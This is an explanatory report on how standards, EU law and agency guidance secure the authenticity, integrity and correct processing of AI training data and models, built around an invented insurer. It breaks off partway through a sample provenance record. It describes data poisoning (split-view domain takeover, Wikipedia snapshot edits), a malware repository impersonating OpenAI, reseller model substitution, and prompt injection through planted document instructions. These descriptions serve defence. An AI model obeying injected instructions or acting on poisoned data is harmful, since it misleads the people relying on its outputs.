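# Securing the authenticity, integrity and correct processing of data in AI systems through standards

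## What the three goals mean and which tools serve them

Data security in artificial intelligence (AI) covers the measures that let people check the data an AI system learns from and acts on, and the computation that turns this data into outputs. Developers train a model on examples, so its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Once in use, the model processes more data, such as questions, documents and sensor readings. Much of the data, and often the model itself, comes from outside the organisation that relies on it.

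Authenticity means that data or a model comes from its claimed source. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation since a stated time. Correct processing means that the stated computation, and no other, ran on the stated data.

Authenticity and integrity have long-standing definitions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *authenticity* as the property that data "originated from its purported source", and *data integrity* as the property that data has not been altered without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored. Correct processing has no equally settled definition, but there are two related terms. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines system integrity as a system's ability to do its intended job free from unauthorised manipulation. Auditors use the term processing integrity, and Linford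 & Co's *What is Processing Integrity and Who Needs it in their SOC 2?* quotes criteria from the American accountants' institute that require processing to be complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Correct processing, as used here, is a weaker property than accuracy, because the right model can run on the right input and still give a wrong answer.

### How each goal can fail alone

In May 2026 a repository called privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its description was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's release of the same name, but OpenAI had nothing to do with it. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), a first-hand report by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how the instructions told users to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The function that fetched the malicious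 commands was named `_verify_checksum_integrity`. The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure that HiddenLayer thinks was almost certainly inflated. Nobody had altered the files between the attacker's upload and the user's disk, and the computers ran the script as written, but the files came from an attacker posing as OpenAI.

An altered file is a different problem. Some large image datasets consist of links to pictures that other people host, and some of those people let their web domains lapse. Whoever buys a lapsed domain can replace the picture behind the link. This attack is called split-view poisoning, a form of data poisoning, which means placing malicious data in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), issued jointly with other agencies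 of the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, describes the attack and puts the price of enough domains to poison a dataset at roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. The list of links is still the curator's own and the training program does what its developers intended, but some of the content has changed since the curator looked at it.

The new picture arguably has a false source too, since the domain has a new owner. Authenticity and integrity are linked in practice. Shirey notes that nobody can verify the origin of an altered data unit, so checking authenticity always requires checking integrity as well. A disk fault that garbles part of a genuine file is a clearer example of losing integrity alone.

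Correct processing fails when a genuine, unaltered file goes through the wrong model. Many users reach large language models through an API, an interface that lets their software exchange text with a provider's computers, and they never see which model processes their data. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting how they obtain access. They tested 24 endpoints at three resellers with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen prompts. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that fingerprints are probabilistic, so a match with some other model supports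 the suspicion of a swap without proving it, and that unstable operation could also produce divergent answers.

Data can be processed incorrectly without anyone acting dishonestly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, in August 2025, the company misrouted some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a compiler bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, and user complaints prompted the investigation.

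It is also not obvious what "the same model" means. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family and a fine-tuned variant as substitutes. It also counts a quantised version, in which the provider stores the model's numbers at lower precision. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for detecting substitution, points out that an honest provider may serve the advertised model differently from the way an auditor would. An auditor who compares every provider with one reference installation will therefore mistake some legitimate choices for fraud. To be checkable, a claim of correct processing has to specify the model's version and the variations the parties accept, including those in numerical precision.

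### Broader definitions in official documents

Official documents often use "integrity" to mean more than the absence of unauthorised change. The NSA guidance takes its definition from a US intelligence community lexicon, which defines data integrity as the degree to which people can trust data "due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformity with business rules. The lexicon adds a narrower sense, the absence of unexpected change, for data in transit. Under the broader definition, a file of unknown origin lacks integrity even if nobody has altered it. A US statute quoted in NIST's glossary also treats authenticity as part of integrity. *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), from the European standards body ETSI, instead defines integrity as assurance of the accuracy and completeness of information and processing methods. This definition covers processing and, through the word "accuracy",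 something close to truth.

These definitions may be adequate for a policy statement, but they are awkward for anyone who has to write a test, because a comparison can show that a file was altered but not whether its contents were accurate to begin with. Shirey explicitly limits data integrity to the constancy of data values, excluding the information they represent and the trustworthiness of their source.

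### The pipeline, with an insurer as the example

In an invented example, an insurer wants software to help its staff with claims. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers set during training) for others to run. It fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on 100,000 of its own past claim records, then connects it to a store of 20,000 policy documents.

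The insurer first collects the data by exporting the records from its claims system. It can vouch for the export, but customers, garages and loss adjusters wrote much of the content. The downloaded model also has a history, including training data that the insurer has probably never seen. ETSI therefore advises anyone who uses a pre-trained model to assess the supply chains of both the model and the data.

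During data preparation, staff or a contractor remove names, repair formats and attach labels such as "paid" or "fraudulent". The 2021 ETSI report describes this stage as the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, malicious or accidental, because the people doing the work need access to the raw data. Preparation also shows why the definition of integrity needs its "stated point", since nearly every record changes at this stage with full authorisation. An assessor who asks whether the training data is unchanged has to specify whether they mean since the export or since a manager approved the cleaned set.

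During training, a program adjusts the weights over many passes through the records. The result depends on the data, the code, the settings and the random numbers the program draws. Recent attacks cited by ETSI degrade a model merely by reordering its training data. The insurer holds back some records to test the trained model. These need as much protection as the training records, because someone who controls the test set can make a bad model look good.

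At release, somebody approves a specific model file and copies it to the machines that will run it. An intruder who replaces the file after approval bypasses every earlier check.

Once deployed, the system also takes in new data. When a claims handler types a question, the software searches the 20,000 policy documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input with the question. The insurer may also let the model call tools, such as a lookup in the payments system. The documents affect the answers even though the model was never trained on them, so a person who can edit a policy can change what staff read about it. An attacker who puts instructions in a document may even get the model to follow them, which is called prompt injection.

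The output, here a draft decision on a claim, comes last. It goes into a letter and may also go back into the claims system. The insurer will take records from that system for its next round of fine-tuning, so an error in the output can become training data.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and trusted execution environments

A hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page policy or a model of many gigabytes, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The insurer can check its copy of the model by computing the hash and comparing it with a reference value. Simpler checksums miss some accidental changes. In Shirey's example, a single parity bit detects flipped bits only if their number is odd. A cryptographic hash must also withstand an adversary who is looking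 for a different file with the same hash. Hashes can also identify known malicious files, and HiddenLayer published the SHA-256 hashes of the malicious scripts so that others could recognise them.

A hash has no author, however. Someone who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside it.

A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Signing software hashes the file and transforms the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient hashes the file again and uses the public key to check that hash against the signature. If they match, the file is the one that the holder of the private key signed. The recipient still has to know who that holder is. The impostor on Hugging Face could have signed every script with their own key, and the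 signatures would have passed. To address this, ETSI mentions confirming directly that the key belongs to its supposed owner, or relying on a trusted third party that certifies who owns which key. For very large datasets and widely shared software, engineers combine hashes and signatures into structures such as Merkle trees and transparency logs.

An attestation is a signed statement, checkable by another party, about how something was made or what software a machine is running. For the insurer, it might state that a particular training program produced the model file with one hash from the dataset with another hash. Such statements are attractive because checking the process directly is so much work. ETSI observes that verifying the complete chain essentially amounts to performing the whole machine learning process again. The signature identifies who made the statement, but whether the statement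 is true depends on the signer's honesty and on how much of the process the signer could observe.

A trusted execution environment reduces the need to trust the operator. It is a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can sign a statement of what it runs. In outline, the processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A distant user then compares that hash with the one they expected, a procedure called remote attestation. If the insurer rents servers from a cloud company, it can use this procedure to confirm that they run the approved software without having to trust the company's staff, though it must still trust the manufacturer. Attestation does not show how good the approved software is. Software with a faulty routine for choosing the next word, like the one that Anthropic found,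 would still have a valid attestation.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who vouched for data, but not that the data is true or harmless. NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry describes assurance that data has not been modified since its signature was created, so any problem introduced before signing remains in the signed file.

Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, and developers train models on them. An attacker can make malicious edits shortly before a snapshot, too late for other editors to find and reverse them. According to an analysis that the NSA guidance cites, this could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The downloaded snapshot would be authentic and its hash would match, but it would contain the false sentences. The insurer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a customer lied in a claim three years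 ago and nobody noticed, the lie is part of the genuine record, and signing the export will preserve it.

Four questions help to establish how much a given security feature is worth:

- What exactly is the claim?
- Who vouches for it?
- Who checks it, and against which reference value?
- What happens when the check fails?

Suppose the insurer's model comes from a web page that shows a hash next to the download link. The hash can only be used to check that the file matches the publisher's release, not to check the data behind the model. The assurance comes from whoever controls the page, who may not be the publisher. If the insurer's engineers copy the hash from the same page as the file, a forger can supply both. The hash also gives no protection unless someone runs the comparison. According to Shirey, a data integrity service can detect and report a change but cannot in general prevent it,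 so the insurer has to decide beforehand that a mismatch stops the release. The NSA guidance similarly tells people who download datasets to discard any item that fails its hash check.

### Technical standards and their verbs

A technical standard sets out agreed requirements for a product, service or process. A recognised body publishes it so that makers, buyers and assessors work from the same text. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a current European Standard, made up mainly of numbered provisions addressed to particular roles. The insurer would be a "Developer", because that role includes anyone who adapts a model, and also a "System Operator", because it deploys the result.

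In a provision, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet before it can claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it can depart from and still conform. ETSI does not allow "must" in its documents except in direct citation. Under the 2025 standard, developers shall document where their public training data came from and how they obtained it, but the standard only recommends that they include details such as the web address and the date of download. A developer that wrote little more than "public web pages" could argue that it had met the requirement, even though nobody could use that record to trace a poisoned page.

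Another provision in the same standard requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available, so that others can verify the components' "authenticity". A hash lets recipients check a component's integrity, but it helps establish authenticity only if they get the hash from the developer by a route that a forger cannot imitate. The provision does not specify such a route or require recipients to check the components against the hashes.

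## What existing standards and laws require

A published European Standard covers AI security, but companies that develop AI for the European market do not have to follow it. Another standard, meant to support the cybersecurity rules in the EU's AI Act, is still a draft. The Act is binding, but its duties on data, logging and cybersecurity will not apply before December 2027. American, international and Chinese texts add detail, but most are not legally binding.

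### EN 304 223, provision by provision

ETSI published an early version of its baseline standard as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the standard itself, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard remains voluntary for companies.

The standard gives duties to the Data Custodian as well as to the Developer and the System Operator, both of which describe the insurer. A Data Custodian is anyone who controls permissions for the data and its integrity, or who sets policies for its use. At the insurer, this might be the team that runs the claims system. One AI system can have several custodians, since some of its data may come from public databases. The role is therefore broad enough to include the operator of a public database, who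 may have no contract with the insurer and may not know that the data trained a claims model.

These provisions bear most directly on authenticity, integrity and correct processing:

| Provision | Role | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | Developer | shall | Keep an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts |
| 5.2.1-2 | Developer, System Operator, Data Custodian | shall | Have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure assets |
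| 5.2.1-3.1 | System Operator | should | Ensure that a known good state can be restored |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developer, System Operator, Data Custodian | shall | Apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developer, System Operator | shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developer | shall | Release hashes for model components made available to others |
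| 5.2.4-2 | Developer | shall | Document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Developer | should | Include the source, such as a web address, and the date and time |
| 5.2.4-3 | Developer | should | Keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration |
| 5.4.2-1 | System Operator | shall | Log system and user actions |

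The requirement to "authenticate" assets does not specify a method. The insurer could meet it by signing its model files and having its servers reject any file without a valid signature. It could arguably also meet it by keeping the files in a password-protected folder. The password would only establish who opened the folder and, unlike a signature, would not show whether a file had been altered.

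ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. Organisations have to repeat it when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, but ETSI does not name any specific checks. A developer who only deletes duplicate rows and repairs dates has in some sense sanitised the data, as has one who spends weeks looking for poisoned examples. The duty also depends on each organisation's access to the data. This is fair to an insurer using another company's model, since it cannot clean training data it has never seen, but it leaves that data to the original developer, who may not follow the standard.

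Two cross-references make this part harder to apply. The standard refers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause covers the software supply chain and poorly documented components and has no provision specifically on securing datasets. For open source, it refers to clause 5.2.2, whose provisions don't mention open source. These look like drafting errors, but an assessor has to work with the published text.

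Public training data has to be documented because people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A developer who then hears about a poisoned page needs to know whether it was in the training set. This duty covers only public data. For the insurer's 100,000 claim records, the standard just recommends that the documentation name the sources, although the general audit trail has to cover datasets in some form.

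A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that shapes how a model responds, so someone who edits it can change every answer without changing the model's weights. Provision 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail that includes the management of prompts over their lifetime, but a log of changes to them is only recommended. A developer might therefore meet the requirement with a dated list of the prompts in use, without recording who changed them.

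No provision of EN 304 223 requires proof that training or inference ran as claimed. The duty to re-run evaluations comes closest, since a test could expose a substituted model, but only one in use at the time of the test. System Operators also have to keep logs, but these are the operators' own record of what happened. Operators and Developers both have to identify measures to secure their training and processing pipelines, but a secure pipeline can still send a request to the wrong server, as Anthropic's did. The standard does not entitle a customer of the shadow APIs described earlier to evidence of which model answered.

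### The AI Act's duties on data, logs and cybersecurity

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its technical duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the rules apply to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. High-risk fields include biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. For insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health cover, so the insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk.

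Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test a model. Their data governance must address how they collected the data, where it came from and how they prepared it, including labelling and cleaning. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The Article does not require hashes, signatures or any other means for an outsider to confirm that the documented dataset is the one used in training.

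Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most systems, it specifies only the log's purposes, which are to help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system after release. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the period of each use, the reference database and the input data that led to a match. Another system's log might omit the version of the model that produced each answer, and the provider could argue that the log still served the stated purposes.

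Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, the most relevant to data security, requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training), inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

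Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which leaves out some failures of correct processing. A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model is a party to the contract, so it is hard to describe it as an outsider exploiting a vulnerability. A misconfigured server involves no attacker. The general duty of accuracy might apply if the answers became bad enough, but Article 15(5) does not require a provider to show which computation took place.

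These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its recitals, delays in preparing standards and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products under EU safety legislation. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reproduction of the official text.

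### How a standard acquires legal effect

The Act sets out its duties in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* states that if a high-risk system conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. A provider can comply by another route, but must then demonstrate compliance itself. Publication of a standard does not by itself create the presumption. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission first reviews each standard and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law.

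CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing these standards through a joint committee. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to be published in support of the Act, EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October as the date it takes legal effect, after citation. A quality management system governs how an organisation runs its processes, so this standard will not specify how to sign a dataset or check a model file.

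EN 304 223 was published seven months before CEN-CENELEC announced that "first" standard. The AI Act is cited in EN 304 223 only as background reading that is not needed for conformance. A provider might use EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice under Article 15, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Standards for the other two articles, 10 and 12, are also unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the draft standards prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18229-1, on logging, as under development. A provider preparing for these articles therefore has very little settled technical detail beyond the wording of the Act.

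### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

The most important draft for protecting data and models is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, May 2026), a set of cybersecurity specifications. Its stated objective is to support Article 15(5), and its scope repeats that paragraph's list of attacks almost word for word. The draft is for providers of high-risk systems, but other providers can use it too. Providers would first describe the system's circumstances, then identify vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks are relevant, choose measures, test them and document the results.

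For both data poisoning and model poisoning, the draft has separate subclauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Detection means identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. Control means limiting or containing the consequences over time. The insurer might prevent poisoning by restricting who can edit the claim records, and detect it by checking the records against hashes taken when a manager approved them. If the hashes didn't match, it might respond by halting the training run, then resolve the problem by restoring a clean copy and training again. Sending every draft decision to a claims handler would be a form of control because it would limit the damage from undetected poisoning.

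The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than EN 304 223 does. It includes the poisoning of data that a system uses during inference or retrieves from a store, so a doctored document among the insurer's 20,000 policies would count. The draft also defines integrity broadly, which is less helpful. It adopts an international definition, "property of accuracy and completeness", that has the same drawback as ETSI's 2021 definition.

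The draft standard prEN 18282 excludes conventional cybersecurity, which it defines as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI, though it notes that conventional requirements still apply. This distinction is hard to draw for data. If an intruder steals an administrator's password and edits the training records, the break-in is conventional but the result is data poisoning. Hashes and signatures also work the same way on a model file as on a spreadsheet. The draft has no normative references, meaning other documents that a user has to apply, so conformity does not require meeting any general security standard. A buyer who knew only that a provider conformed to the draft would have little assurance about the servers that held the model's weights.

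Some techniques are not mature or available for every kind of system, so the draft also lets a provider use an alternative where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable" and justify it in the technical documentation. Some flexibility seems unavoidable, but the assessor then has to judge the quality of a written justification, and providers who lack a capability have an incentive to describe it as unattainable.

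No clause in the draft is devoted to proving which computation produced a model or an output. Its testing provisions cover resistance to poisoning and other attacks, which is separate from whether the system answering requests a month later is the one that passed the test.

National bodies collected comments on the draft in an enquiry that began on 7 May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, cost from €149.80 and gave 15 July as the closing date. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the draft, lists it as not harmonised and gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. Until publication, the draft may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard, as its cover warns.

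prEN 18282 may change less than that warning suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the committee skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then considered only for the next version, and work on that version begins immediately after publication. If prEN 18282 takes this route, the objections that experts raised in summer 2026 will not affect the first edition.

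EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January 2027 could give a presumption of conformity from April, almost eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. This estimate rests on only one example, however, and the Commission may need longer to review a standard on a subject where the techniques are less settled.

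### The agencies' ten practices

The data security guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies issued in May 2025 is advice, with no legal force of its own. Its intended readers are organisations that use AI in their daily work, particularly defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance, with a signed, append-only record of changes.
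2. Verify data with checksums and hashes during storage and transport.
3. Sign original datasets and later revisions, using quantum-resistant signature standards.
4. Use trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves for processing.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing.
7. Store data on devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules.
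8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Repeat data security risk assessments.

The first four practices contain most of the relevant material, since practices 5 to 9 deal mainly with confidentiality. These four are more specific than the corresponding provisions of EN 304 223. ETSI requires organisations to authenticate assets, while the agencies advise that whoever changes data should sign the revised version. If a contractor relabelled 500 of the insurer's claim records as fraudulent, the signature would identify the contractor. But the agencies make much the same mistake as ETSI about hashes, describing them as safeguarding the information's authenticity.

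The guidance also says that an organisation should verify the certificate of its training database at the start of each run. If the check fails, it should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. EN 304 223 has no rule this definite. The agencies acknowledge that an append-only database makes it awkward to delete old material. The insurer would soon face this problem, since it may have to erase a former customer's records under data protection law.

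For correct processing, the agencies recommend secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, to keep data protected and unaltered during computation. They do not recommend that the operator give outsiders an attestation of what ran in the enclave, so the guidance protects the owner's computation but offers little to a customer who doubts the owner.

The agencies say that buyers of data and models from elsewhere should "strongly consider" requiring formal certification that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. This assurance is weak because it covers only known compromised data, so a supplier who had never looked for poisoned data could truthfully sign it. The agencies add that dataset curators and model developers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works, such as test results. That evidence would be considerably more useful to the insurer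 than a signed declaration.

### NIST, ISO/IEC and Chinese texts

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and tailor them to a type of system. A concept paper from August 2025 proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The catalogue already covers detecting unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information (SI-7) and the provenance of systems, components and their data (SR-4). An overlay can specify how these controls apply to a training set or a file of model weights.

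The December 2025 preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile applied the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A profile helps an organisation prioritise desired outcomes rather than setting pass-or-fail requirements. Federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53 to their own systems, but these NIST texts are voluntary for private developers unless a customer puts them in a contract.

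ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC adapted the draft's definition of data poisoning for prEN 18282. Because it provides guidance rather than "shall" provisions, an organisation cannot fail to conform to it.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which Portail Qualité lists as published, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, including how to measure and manage it. The series helps with Article 10's requirement for relevant and largely error-free data, but it is less useful against attackers, who can supply poisoned records with every field complete and every date in the right format. ISO/IEC 24970, a separate international standard on AI system logging, was still under development in July 2026.

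China combines binding rules with recommended standards. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to take steps to improve the quality of training data. Two recommended national standards, marked as such by the "T" in their numbers, took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652 covers the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data, and GB/T 45654 sets out basic security requirements for generative AI services.

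That label may understate these standards' weight. GB/T 45654 builds on TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 that providers used to prepare the security assessments they file with regulators. It told providers to assess a source before collecting from it and to reject one with too much unlawful content. They also had to keep a licence, a collection record or a contract, depending on how they had obtained the data. These records would help someone trace a poisoned dataset, but the rules are mainly meant to control content, so a genuine, unaltered text from a well-documented source can still be unacceptable because of its subject.

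### Whether to prescribe results or methods

Most of these texts state a result and leave the method to the developer. The main argument for this is that techniques change faster than standards. The NSA guidance describes filtering malicious training data as an active area of research, particularly at web scale, and calls it "impractical to prescribe precise methods". A standard that named a particular poisoned-data detector could oblige companies to keep running it long after attackers had learned to evade it. Systems also differ, so a check that suits 100,000 claim records may be useless for billions of web pages or for images.

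The argument against a requirement as general as "checks and sanitisation" is that assessors cannot compare the results. Suppose one insurer runs a script for a minute to remove blank rows, and another spends three weeks tracing odd records to their authors. Both could claim conformity, and a buyer could not tell the difference from that claim. An assessor who wanted to reject the first insurer's work would have no wording to rely on, and a different assessor might well accept it. Careful developers also cannot know in advance how much work will be enough. The problem grows when a standard becomes harmonised, since a weak result would then carry a legal presumption of conformity.

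Critics of outcome-based wording expect it to leave assessors relying on the provider's own justification. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to partly address this, and its scope refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The standard can safely leave the choice of technique open if those criteria lead two assessors to the same decision about the same evidence, but the weakness will remain if the criteria themselves mostly rely on the provider's justification.

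The argument from rapid change is strong for poison detection but much weaker for hashes and signatures. Engineers have used both for decades and check them in nearly the same way for every type of AI system. A standard could require recipients to obtain the reference hash by a separate route and reject any file that fails the comparison, while listing acceptable algorithms in an annex that is easier to revise. The agencies' guidance is already specific on some points and open on others. It names an encryption method and a storage standard but leaves open how to filter training data. For one of its security levels, it still cites FIPS 140-2, which FIPS 140-3 has superseded.

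### Coverage of the three goals

In the table, "required" means that a text contains a mandatory provision, even if the text is voluntary or does not yet apply. The texts cover integrity most fully, largely because of concern about data poisoning. The nearest requirements to correct processing are for logs and tests, which do not prove what computation was run.

| Text | Force in December 2026 | Authenticity | Integrity | Correct processing |
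|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Required, with no method for authenticating assets | Required, but recipients need not check released hashes | Absent; logs and repeated evaluations required |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | No separate clause | Required where appropriate, as measures against poisoning | No separate clause |
| AI Act, Articles 10, 12 and 15 | Law, applicable from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly required, through attention to the origin of data | Required, as resilience against poisoning | Absent; event logs required |
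| Agencies' ten practices | Advice | Recommended, through signatures and provenance records | Recommended, through hashes and signatures | Partly recommended, through secure enclaves |
| NIST SP 800-53, the basis for the AI overlays | Applies to US federal systems, voluntary for others | Covered by the provenance control | Covered by the integrity control | No control specific to AI training or inference |
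| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance, in draft in May 2026 | At most recommended | At most recommended | At most recommended |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Published, voluntary | Indirect, through data quality management | Indirect, through data quality management | Absent; the subject is data |
| Chinese standards on generative AI data | Recommended, alongside binding rules | Recommended, through records of the source | Secondary to control of content | Absent; the subject is data |

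## Recording where data came from

EN 304 223 does not specify what form developers should use to document the sources of their public training data. The usual form is a provenance record, which describes where data or a model came from and what people and programs have done to it since. In 2021 ETSI looked for legal, policy or standards frameworks that specifically covered data supply chain security and found none. Several formats for provenance records now exist, but few require signatures, and no format can establish that the first entry in a record is true.

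### What to log at collection

The first entry needs the most care because people can rarely reconstruct it later. Web pages change, and the employee who ran an export may leave the company. A useful first entry contains:

- the source, described precisely enough for someone else to find it, such as a web address or a database name and query
- the date and time of collection
- the licence or other right to use the data, with a copy of the terms as they stood that day
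- the person or program that collected the data, and the organisation responsible
- a hash of the file exactly as it arrived

The hash has to be taken before any cleaning. Some spreadsheet programs change dates or drop leading zeros from policy numbers when a user merely opens and saves a file. A hash taken afterwards would record the damaged version as the original. The NSA guidance also advises organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and to sign it at that point.

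The source of data is often different from its supplier. For example, the insurer might buy 12,000 repair invoices from a data broker, although garages wrote them. The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, has published provenance standards with separate fields for issuer and source. According to the CDP Institute, the standards identify the legal entity that created the data, even if another organisation issued the dataset.

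### Adding an entry for each change

Every later entry records the hashes of its inputs and output, the operation, the software version and settings, and the person responsible. Since each input is the output of an earlier entry, a reader can trace the training file back to the original export. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), published by the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for such chains, consisting of entities (here, files), activities that use or generate them, and agents responsible for the activities.

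When someone merges two files, the entry lists both, and the new file inherits the restrictions of each. If one input's licence prohibits commercial use, a record that gives only the other's licence is wrong. Each row also needs an identifier for its source, because an entry about the whole file cannot show where each row came from. These identifiers take up almost no storage for the insurer. A 32-byte hash for each of a billion web documents would take up 32 gigabytes.

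The entry for filtering should include the rule and a list of the records it removed, because an attacker can bias a dataset just by deleting records. If someone removed every rejected claim from one garage, all the remaining rows would still be genuine. The entry for relabelling should include the old and new labels, the person who changed them and the instructions that person followed.

The entry for generated data needs to list the generating model as an input, along with the prompts, the settings and any real records used in the prompts. A developer using the model through an API can log only the model name that the provider reported, and the audit of shadow APIs described earlier found that resellers sometimes serve a different model. Few developers can trace the generating model's own training data, so this part of the record usually goes back no further than the model.

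The NSA guidance advises storing each permanently altered item, such as a cropped image, as a new entry and documenting the changes. Temporary alterations are exempt, so a training program that flips images in memory does not create millions of entries.

The record also has to stay with the data. If it is in a separate file, people can easily lose it when they copy the dataset. Metadata inside the data file is copied with it, as signed content credentials are in images, but many data formats have no room for such metadata. A registry indexed by the file's hash still works if someone renames the file, but not if they save it in another format. For tables like the insurer's, a registry combined with row identifiers is probably the most durable choice.

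### A complete record for one claim file

The record below covers an invented file of motor claims, part of the insurer's 100,000 records. The hashes are shortened.

```
FILE: motor-claims-2023-train.csv
Current hash (SHA-256): e81c...07ba    Rows: 24,840

ENTRY 1: COLLECTION
  Source:         claims database, motor claims closed in 2023
  Query:          export-motor.sql, version 4
  Written by:     customers, garages, loss adjusters
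  Collected:      2 March 2026, 09:14 UTC
  Collector:      A. Novak, claims data team
  Responsible:    the insurer (legal name, company number)
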